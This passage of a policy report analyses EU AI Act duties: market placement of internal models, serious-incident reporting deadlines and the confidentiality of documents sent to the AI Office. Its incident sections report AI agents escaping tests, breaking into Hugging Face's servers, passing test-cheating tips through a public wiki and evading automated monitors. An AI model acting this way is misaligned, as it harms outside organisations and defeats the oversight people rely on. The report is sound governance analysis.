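The law firm Freshfields lists the examples that the Commission's guidelines give of placing a model on the market. Most are ordinary forms of release, such as a chatbot on a website or a copy on a customer's servers, but the last is use for internal processes. According to Weil, the guidelines keep the conditions in recital 97, so the Commission accepts that only some internal use counts as market placement. The guidelines leave open whether internal use for AI research counts. They are also non-binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* points out.

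The AI Office's conduct suggests that it does not consider testing wholly outside its authority. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office's first formal requests for information included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Some lawyers object that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Office's authority. The requests do not show which reading the Office holds, because companies with models on the market must give it information about those models anyway.

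### A research model that is never released

A company that already sells one model might train another above the 10^25 threshold for its own researchers only. Such models exist, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

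On the narrow reading, the company owes neither a notification nor a Model Report for the research model, though the AI Office still has the company's Framework. Kwon and Casper expect regulators in this position to see company policy and eventual incidents but little about what the internal model can do. They think the Code's duty to report incidents covers models that are never released, but Küsters sees no clear channel for such reports.

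The Office might still learn of the research model from the product's Model Report. The six-month plan in that report should mention the research model if it will help to develop the product, but the mention could be a single line and need not include the research model's test results.

On the wide reading, the company must notify the Commission and submit a full Model Report by the day its European staff start using the model. The Office would get test results, samples and any available reports from outside evaluators. Kwon and Casper accept that integrating an internal model places it on the market, but they write that internal models need no Model Report because that requirement depends on market placement. If they are right about integration, the report is due when internal use begins.

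### Four months of internal use, then release

In the calendar above, the company submits its notification on 15 February 2027 and releases the model on 1 September. If its staff start using the model on 1 May, the notification does not reveal that date.

If market placement means the public release, the Model Report is due on 1 September. It must describe how the company "has been" using the model, so the Office learns about the four months of internal use only afterwards. If the company starts with an interim report, that description can wait until 22 September, nearly five months after the internal use began. Under the lifecycle argument, the company would have to assess the risks before it started using the model in May, and it would have records that the Office could request, but only if the Office knew there was something to request.

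If internal use counts as market placement, the report is due on 1 May, but it might not stay accurate for long. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep changing an internal model, for instance by training it on its own code, connecting it to other systems or splitting it into several versions. The duty to update the report might not cover these changes, because the company could treat each one as minor even if together they made the model much more capable.

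The Office also might not receive the notification in February. On the narrow reading, a company that has not decided whether to release a model could call it a research model and notify the Office only when it decides to sell it. The Office would then miss the only early document it would otherwise receive under both readings.

### An unreleased successor to a model on the market

How a company builds a successor model determines what the Office learns about it. If the company continues to train the model it already sells, the result is "never a new model", according to the summary of the Commission's rule in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The successor therefore counts as already on the market, and Article 2(8) does little to exempt the company because it covers only work done before a model is placed on the market. Even supporters of the narrow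 reading would have to accept this, unless they reject the Commission's definition of a model.

Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions of the model that the company offers on the market "and/or" uses, including how their risks and safeguards differ. An internal version therefore belongs in the report on the released one. The company might put off updating the report by arguing that a version outsiders cannot reach does not weaken its case for the released version. But the six-monthly update should still include the change, unless one of its exceptions applies.

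A successor that comes from a new pre-training run is a separate model and has to be analysed afresh. If the company plans to release it, the Office gets a notification with a compute figure. The existing model's report includes a high-level account of how more advanced models may differ from it, and should mention any use of the existing model to develop the successor. The Office receives the successor's own test results when the company releases it or, on the wide reading, when internal use begins. The Office could therefore know much more about one successor than about another with the same abilities, depending only on whether the company began a new pre-training run.

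### Who could settle it

The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act, but the Commission could act sooner by revising its guidelines to state whether AI research inside a company is a "purely internal" process. Küsters suggests using the Code or guidance under Article 55 to explain how companies should report incidents that occur in tests before release. The Code could clarify that procedure for its signatories, but a new version could not extend the rules to models that the Act doesn't cover.

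## What must be reported when something goes wrong, and what did the cases of 2026 show?

Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office when they happen, without waiting for a release or a scheduled update. The AI Act requires them to report "without undue delay", and Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic tested these rules in 2026.

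### Deadlines and contents

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, as the website Standard Intelligence summarises it, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

In the safety chapter, as hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

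- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. This includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters, even if the model itself copies them out.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights rules.

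The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere. They run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and they also apply if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The company may take longer only in exceptional circumstances.

The two-day and fifteen-day limits come from the Code, although *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) attributes them to Article 55. A company that has not signed the Code only has to meet the vaguer legal standard.

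The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. A company could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the four harms in the Act's definition. However, the Code lists serious breaches alongside deaths and damaged infrastructure, and a separate deadline for them would have little purpose if most of them were not reportable.

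In the first report, the company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence linking it to the incident. It also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. It can leave out anything it does not yet know, as long as it says so. The root-cause analysis can come later, along with any related patterns the company has seen while monitoring the model on the market, such as data on near misses.

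Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved when the company has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so there is no fixed date by which the final report must be sent. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

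Reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. A recital to the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. It adds that whether the principle will hold in practice remains to be seen.

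The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It expected the template to make reporting more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A template mainly helps a company that has already decided to report. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents is for "high-risk" AI systems, a different category under the Act. Latham & Watkins notes that the guidance does not address the duty in Article 55, although companies may use it as a reference point.

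### Break-ins at outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The models were running as agents, working through tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities, but it had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

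OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen signs of trouble well before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed testing on 7 July.

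The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, and the company connected this to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face, then told the public on 21 July.

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits this case best. It is harder to decide when the five days began, because OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour in stages.

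| What OpenAI staff knew | Date | First report due, if the period began then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents had reached the internet without permission | About 26 May | About 31 May |
| An alert came from agents in the hacking test | 27 June | 2 July |
| Agents had taken control of an internal service | 5 July | 10 July |
| Agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 25 July |

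The last row gives the safest reading, because a company can't know that its model was involved in a breach before it knows of the breach. The first two rows describe agents breaking the rules of a test, which is hard to call a serious breach given what staff understood at the time.

The third row is harder to decide. Agents had controlled the service since 26 June, which most security teams would call a breach. If it was a serious breach, OpenAI had to report it to the AI Office by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Office would have had little time to act, but it would have known that the agents had already taken over one system and that OpenAI had resumed testing. OpenAI could argue that the breach affected only its own research equipment and caused none of the four harms in the Act.

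If the period began on 20 July, OpenAI was allowed to announce the breach publicly on 21 July and send its first report to the AI Office up to four days later. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders learn when a company filed one only if the company or the Commission tells them.

OpenAI voluntarily gave the public a detailed explanation about two months before the Code would have required a complete one for the AI Office. If OpenAI had filed on 25 July, its first update would have been due on 22 August, with a root-cause analysis only if one was available. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Even if it had considered the incident resolved that day, its final report to the AI Office would not have been due until 25 October.

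All of this assumes the duty covers the models involved. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that a company never releases, but it would cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the breach if that model was on the market by July.

Anthropic has also disclosed that one of its models got out of a test and into the systems of three outside organisations. The five-day deadline would again seem to apply, running from the day Anthropic became aware that its model was involved, regardless of when the access took place. Anthropic might not need to file three reports, because the Code lets a company include similar incidents in its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period and the company meets the first deadline. Otherwise, each incident needs its own report.

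### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents left about 18,000 messages, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), although other counts are lower. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the activity to May and June. Nolan reports that the agents shared tips for cheating on tests OpenAI was giving them.

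The public learned of this from outside researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, who reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

Accounts differ on whether the researchers were also the first to notice. Stanciuc describes the activity as undetected until late August. Nolan reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, and in its first statement it did not say when it had found out. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company did say it had treated the episode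 as misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended), similar to cases it had already shared. This wording suggests that someone at OpenAI had assessed the episode before the researchers published.

None of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents did not have to break in, and their messages there were hardly a serious cybersecurity breach. The fifteen-day deadline requires serious harm, and there is little sign of that on a wiki that people had almost stopped using. If that deadline did apply, it would run from the date OpenAI discovered the incident. Had the company learned of it on 14 August, three weeks before the researchers published, its first report would have been due on 29 August.

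Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission knew before the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that this date determines whether the company reported without undue delay. It adds that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. OpenAI may have considered the incident reportable or filed as a precaution.

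Regnier said incident reports had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) described the Commission as investigating, while Regnier said it was monitoring the situation and was in close contact with OpenAI.

The report may have given the Commission information that other authorities lacked. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Nolan, Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

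### Misbehaviour without demonstrated harm

As with the wiki, the Code did not clearly require a report of the first signs of trouble in the Hugging Face case. In late May, agents had already got around OpenAI's limits on their access to the internet and to each other, but nobody had shown that anyone had been harmed. A company can therefore see its models repeatedly evade restrictions and have no clear duty to tell the AI Office until the models damage something.

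The Code calls such events "near misses", meaning situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company does not have to report a near miss on its own. It includes near misses only when it reports a serious incident, as one of the patterns it found while monitoring a model on the market. This excludes near misses in tests of an unreleased model, which is where OpenAI saw the warning signs. If the behaviour in such tests undermined the company's safety case for a released model, the company would have to update the Model Report instead, but the deadline for that is looser.

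OpenAI complained in September that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web replied that OpenAI had agreed to one by signing the Code, but conceded that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the Code's categories.

One reason to require harm before an incident must be reported is that the AI Office would otherwise receive a great many trivial reports. AI models misbehave in tests all the time, often by taking simple shortcuts such as looking up the answers, and OpenAI describes most of the cheating it sees this way. But a model that escapes a test may do no damage only by chance, or because it found nothing useful outside. Its escape reveals much the same about its abilities and tendencies as one that causes harm, and is more useful as an early warning because there is still time to respond.

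### Who has to notice

The Code relies on the company to discover incidents. Signatories must look for them in media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users and other companies how to report them. These sources help when an incident leaves traces outside the company. The researchers could reconstruct the wiki pages because the edit history was public, but they could not have reconstructed messages on OpenAI's internal servers.

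OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the Hugging Face breach, and people looked into both. But the information did not reach everyone who needed it. According to the technical report, an internal team had seen some of the agents' message board activity in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that agents had built the board or what their communication meant. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

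The reporting deadlines start when the "Signatory" becomes aware, but the Code's glossary does not define awareness. If one team's knowledge is enough, a reporting period can begin before senior managers know anything. A company gains time when its staff are slow to pass on bad news if only managers' knowledge counts. The clause on reasonable suspicion favours an early start, but somebody still has to recognise that an event may be a serious incident.

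The company also makes that judgement itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the public summary of its Framework under the Code, describes how staff triage and investigate a possible incident and then analyse whether the law requires a report. Its list of ways to detect an incident includes being told by regulators or the press. The document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and includes internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around its oversight mechanisms.

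OpenAI has since improved its chances of noticing such a breach. It had not used its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests involved. OpenAI later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

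These monitors may work less well on newer models. Nolan reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra, the model it was releasing in September, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. Conventional security tools have limits too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face but put less effort into avoiding humans. A company that relies on automated checks could therefore learn of an incident late and still meet every reporting deadline.

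### Proposed remedies

The guidance Küsters proposed on incidents in pre-release tests could settle some of these questions without new legislation. It could clarify whether a breach of the company's own servers counts, and whose knowledge starts the reporting period. It would help less with harmless misbehaviour, because the Act itself lists the harms and guidance cannot extend that list. Signatories could agree in the next version of the Code to report certain near misses, such as any case where a model gets out of a closed test environment.

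Another proposal would have an independent body investigate AI accidents, as air accident investigators do after a crash. Under the Code, the company writes its own root-cause analysis. METR and Redwood's investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can add, but OpenAI cooperated with it. A permanent body with legal powers would not need a company's cooperation, although someone would still have to report accidents to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries for lessons on how the United States could set up incident reporting for AI.

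Other proposals would make the information public. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then check a company's explanation against the record. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. Johnston wants to expand them so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company is involved.

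OpenAI promised a disclosure framework when it confirmed the wiki incident, and published it eleven days later, on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains which cases OpenAI will disclose, how it will decide and what each report will contain. OpenAI published it with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) covered these as new disclosures in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The framework covers misalignment itself, so it can include cases without demonstrated harm, which the Code largely leaves out. But it is voluntary and applies only to OpenAI, and publishing a case under it does not replace a report to the AI Office where the Code requires one.

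## Who may read what companies send to Brussels?

A company can publish its own Framework, Model Report or incident report at any time, but the officials who receive these documents cannot publish them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep the contents confidential, and the EU Treaty adds a duty of professional secrecy.

### The duty of confidentiality

Article 78 binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*). They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect inspections and investigations, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The Commission could therefore withhold a document to protect its own investigation even if the company that sent it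 did not object to its release.

Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The duty to delete could become awkward for the AI Office, which has good reason to keep old Frameworks to compare a company's forecasts over the years.

The article has several exceptions:

- Trade secrets lose their protection in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.
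- The Commission and national authorities keep their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings.
- Duties to provide information under national criminal law still apply.
- The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

The exception for warnings, which lets the Commission alert governments to a dangerous capability, matters most for anyone hoping for early notice of a capability gain. The article does not specify how much detail a warning may contain.

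Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and the amending law of July 2026 left it unchanged.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars members of the EU institutions, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies. The duty continues after they leave, so an AI Office engineer who takes a job at an AI company may not disclose what its competitors submitted.

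Recital (d) of the Code's safety chapter, as hosted by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that the AI Office will treat everything sent under the chapter according to Article 78. That article probably covers these documents anyway, because it applies to all information that authorities obtain "in carrying out their tasks". The recital's main effect is to reassure companies that volunteering a document does not weaken its protection.

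### Officials in Brussels and the member states

AI Office staff are the intended readers. At another EU body, the European Labour Authority, the *Standard handling instructions for ELA documents marked SENSITIVE* (2024) limit internal access to people who need a document for official purposes.

Article 78 does not separate the AI Office from the rest of the Commission. A competition official investigating an AI company might find its Model Report very useful, and the article does not explicitly forbid that use. Lawmakers did set such a limit on the AI Office's new powers over AI systems. Article 75a, in the amending law on EUR-Lex, lets the Office use what it collects under those powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. Other departments' use of Model Reports is governed by the general duty of secrecy and whatever internal access rules the Commission applies.

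Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, national authorities must go through the AI Office to get the technical documentation that every provider keeps, and must strictly need it for their supervisory work. Typically, an authority would be checking a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, that one company has built on another's model. The safety chapter has no similar procedure for Model Reports, which companies send only to the AI Office. The Office could still share one under its general right to exchange information with other authorities. National authorities receive serious incident reports directly, where applicable.

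### Outside experts

The 60 members of the Scientific Panel have each signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission. This does not entitle them to browse the AI Office's files. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how they can obtain confidential information from a company:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur and up to two contributors for a particular task.
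2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, authorise the rapporteur to ask for the information.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task is impossible without it and that the request goes no further than necessary.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete request. If it agrees, the Commission can send the company a formal request for information.
5. The rapporteur describes how the group will keep the answer safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

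At most three people can then read the answer, for a limited time. But the panel needs a majority of its members, or 31 votes, to issue a formal alert. If an alert depended on information obtained this way, at least 28 of those voting for it would not have seen the evidence. They would have to trust their colleagues or find enough support in public sources.

The procedure covers information that the Commission requests from a company on the panel's behalf. The regulation does not explain how members could read a Model Report that the Office already has. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). Model Reports would be useful for all three subjects, but it isn't public whether any member had read one.

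The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to check an expert's security arrangements first. The expert must follow Article 339 and the data protection duties in Article 78, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert fails to keep information safe. To judge independence, the Commission also looks at the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, which helps keep one company's secrets from people who work for another.

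### A rival's lawyers

A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, and the Commission's file may contain documents from that company's competitors. Suppose the Commission is preparing to fine company A and has put company B's Model Report in the file to compare the two companies' safety tests. Once the Commission has sent A its preliminary findings, A can ask for access to the file.

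Under Article 8 of the 2026 regulation, A receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with B's secrets blacked out. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom A must name in advance, can read the whole unredacted file. They may not tell A what the protected parts contain or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to B outweighs the document's importance for A's defence.

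If one of these advisers joins A or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years after it ends, the Commission must be told, and the adviser must confirm that they no longer have the documents. They can still take the job, and a technical expert who understood a new training method will still remember it.

Article 9 makes it harder for companies to claim that everything they submit is confidential. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim and supply a non-confidential version. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. The Commission can also reject a claim or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, but the company then has a week to object. If it objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

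These checks apply to documents in formal proceedings. A company that submits a routine Model Report does not have to say which parts are trade secrets or why.

### Could a journalist obtain a Model Report?

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to request documents held by the Commission, including those it has received from companies, without giving a reason. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. When an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission should release the rest.

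A journalist can therefore ask for a Model Report, but will probably get a refusal or a heavily redacted copy. The closest precedent concerns the social media platform X, which had to submit a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, a journalist asked for the 2023 report and the Commission refused to assess whether it could release any of it. The Commission cited X's commercial interests, an ongoing investigation and an independent audit. The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, found it unreasonable to presume that the whole report was secret without examining it.

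That reasoning would help someone who wanted a Model Report, since much of the report describes procedures and responsibilities that competitors could hardly exploit. But the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release anything. The Commission declined to follow a recommendation to give a journalist more access to documents on child protection legislation, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request*. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes internal Commission guidance on refusing access without individual assessment during certain investigations, even where the EU courts have not yet approved this.

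Even an individual assessment may not lead to disclosure. In a case about a raw materials project, the European Ombudsman inspected the documents and agreed that releasing them would harm the company. The environmental information in them did not create an overriding public interest. Someone asking for a Model Report would have to argue that severe risks from AI weigh more heavily.

Requests for the Commission's own papers on the AI Act have gone better. In *AI Act presentation*, Schmalenberger requested and received slides on how the Act interacts with other EU laws. But the process can be slow enough for a frontier company to release a successor to the model someone was asking about. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) reports that an inquiry into the refusal to release parts of four documents about the draft AI Act ran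 from 19 February to 5 November 2024, when the Commission settled the case.

A narrow request probably has a better chance of succeeding. For instance, a journalist could ask only for the date on which OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, since that date is not a trade secret.

### One sentence in a Model Report

Suppose a company writes in its Model Report that a new method cut data traffic between sites by 99 per cent, so it trained the model in four data centres on two continents. Measure 7.5 covers such techniques if they materially change the risk landscape.

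| Possible reader | Could they lawfully read the sentence? |
| --- | --- |
| AI Office official reviewing the model | Yes |
| Engineer in another Commission department | Yes, if the AI Office needs their advice on the method |
| National authority checking a recruitment tool built on the model | Probably not, because the method reveals little about the tool |
| Scientific Panel rapporteur and two contributors | Yes, if their task requires it and the AI Office agrees |
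| The other 57 panel members | Not through the panel's request procedure |
| Expert appointed to test the model's hacking skills | Only if the method matters for the test |
| A competitor's staff | No |
| A competitor's named outside advisers | Only if the report is in the file of a case against that competitor |
| Journalist or academic | They may ask, but the Commission would almost certainly black it out |

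Until the company publishes the sentence, a few dozen people at most are likely to see it. It could matter to many governments, because monitoring AI development by watching the largest data centres becomes harder if companies can train a frontier model across several smaller sites. The Commission could warn member states that distributed training had become much easier without explaining how the method worked.

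### Protecting the documents from theft

The AI Office's files are an attractive target for thieves because they bring together confidential information from competing companies. A Model Report describes the company's security measures and the known limits of its safeguards, which would help someone planning an attack. It may also contain samples from tests on biological weapons or hacking. It does not contain the model's parameters, so a thief could not use it to run the model.

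Companies submit these documents through EU SEND, a platform that encrypts messages, checks that nobody has altered them, requires two-factor login and records transfers, according to *EU SEND*, a European Commission page for companies dealing with its competition department. These features mostly protect documents on their way to the Commission. Once an official has downloaded a report, its safety depends on the Commission's computers and staff. Article 78 requires "adequate and effective" cybersecurity but doesn't set a particular standard.

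Each additional reader adds another way for a document to leak. This is a reasonable argument for withholding test results on weapons from most panel members. It is less convincing for a company's forecast of when it will reach its next risk tier, because knowing that date wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

### What secrecy gains and costs

Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a system in which the more sensitive the information is, the smaller its audience. Companies pressed for such protection while the experts were drafting the Code. One objection, in a submission published in the German Bundestag's lobby register, was that detailed documentation would endanger trade secrets and create "information hazards", meaning facts that could help someone cause harm.

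Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because a company that expected competitors to read its answers would have every reason to keep them as vague as the Code allows. But confidentiality also removes one deterrent to vagueness. If a company describes its use of AI in research in one empty sentence, no outside expert can point this out, and a competitor that gave a full account will never know that it did more.

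Companies can also stretch the definition of a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that firms might call basic features of their systems proprietary and so undermine the AI Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems. Companies have the same incentive with Model Reports, where they rarely have to defend such claims.

The greatest drawback is that outsiders cannot check the AI Office's judgement. If the Office reads a Model Report and does nothing, the public can't tell whether the model was safe, the evidence was poor or the staff missed something. The Scientific Panel is a partial remedy, because the Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. A panel member could therefore tell the public that a company's tests were too weak without publishing the tests,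 but only if the AI Office had let that member see them.

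## What do forecasters of fast AI progress want companies to disclose?

Some forecasters who expect very fast AI progress want companies to tell the public much of what the Code's signatories tell only the AI Office. The most detailed proposals come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the AI Futures Project, the non-profit he directs. In 2024, Kokotajlo wanted companies to announce major new capabilities. By 2026, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to open nearly all AI research to the public.

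### The 2024 proposal

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing hope that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, was less worried. On a podcast with Kokotajlo, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball argued that some of the hype and fears about AI are overblown because institutions adopt new technology slowly. But he found Kokotajlo's warnings hard to dismiss because Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had described the AI of 2024 so accurately.

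They had also disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. A few weeks later they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in Time magazine. They argued that the few companies doing the most advanced research rarely publish it, so the public cannot sensibly discuss whether or how to regulate it, and might support harmful laws or do nothing when a law is needed.

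The article proposes four measures, which governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

- Companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. They need not explain how they achieved it, and the US government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already did this to some extent.
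- Companies publish safety cases, which are arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. These would cover internal models, and companies could redact trade secrets. No regulator would have to approve them.
- The law protects employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks, with the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

Apart from the protection for employees, all of this is meant for the public.

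Announcing new capabilities helps most with early warning because companies don't have to release a model first. If a company found in March that a model could carry out a whole research project unaided, the public would learn of it that spring, even if the company didn't release the model until September. A government would still learn from an anonymous announcement that such AI exists, but outsiders couldn't question the company about its safeguards.

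But as with the Code's risk tiers, the company defines what counts as a major capability, and it could set its thresholds far apart.

### The case against secret AGI

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. They presented it as a forecast, not advice. Kokotajlo made his policy argument separately, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

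The essay starts from a guess that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. In 2026, METR estimated a shorter gap of about two months. Kokotajlo expected the gap to grow as companies approached AGI. He thought their leaders would fear that the public would turn against them, that competitors would race harder to catch up, and that the government might shut them down. Secrecy would also become easier, because fewer people would need to know about a new capability once AI did most of a company's research.

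A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their concerns to act on. That group might have to decide, for instance, whether to redesign a system so that people could monitor its thoughts, even though this would be very expensive and make the system less capable. Kokotajlo thinks the company would include the White House partly for protection, because a president already involved in the project would regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

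Kokotajlo fears that such a group would wrongly conclude that its AI was safe. Some faults cause an AI to hide them, and even one could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than its overseers. If the group was right and the AI did obey, those few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else. The argument against secrecy therefore doesn't depend on whether the technical safety work succeeds.

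Kokotajlo once believed that openness was dangerous because it would start a race, and whoever cut the most corners would win. Three things changed this view: the race seemed to be happening anyway, Kokotajlo had not taken the concentration of power seriously enough, and there was a middle way between publishing a model's parameters and hiding everything.

The essay suggests several commitments along that middle way. Chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would publish its best internal results on all important capabilities. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally. It would keep a public safety case up to date and let employees criticise it publicly without approval. Kokotajlo was less confident in these measures than in the argument for them.

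Giving researchers access to models goes well beyond the 2024 proposal. Researchers who can use a model can try to prove the company's test results wrong, instead of having to trust that the company tested the model properly.

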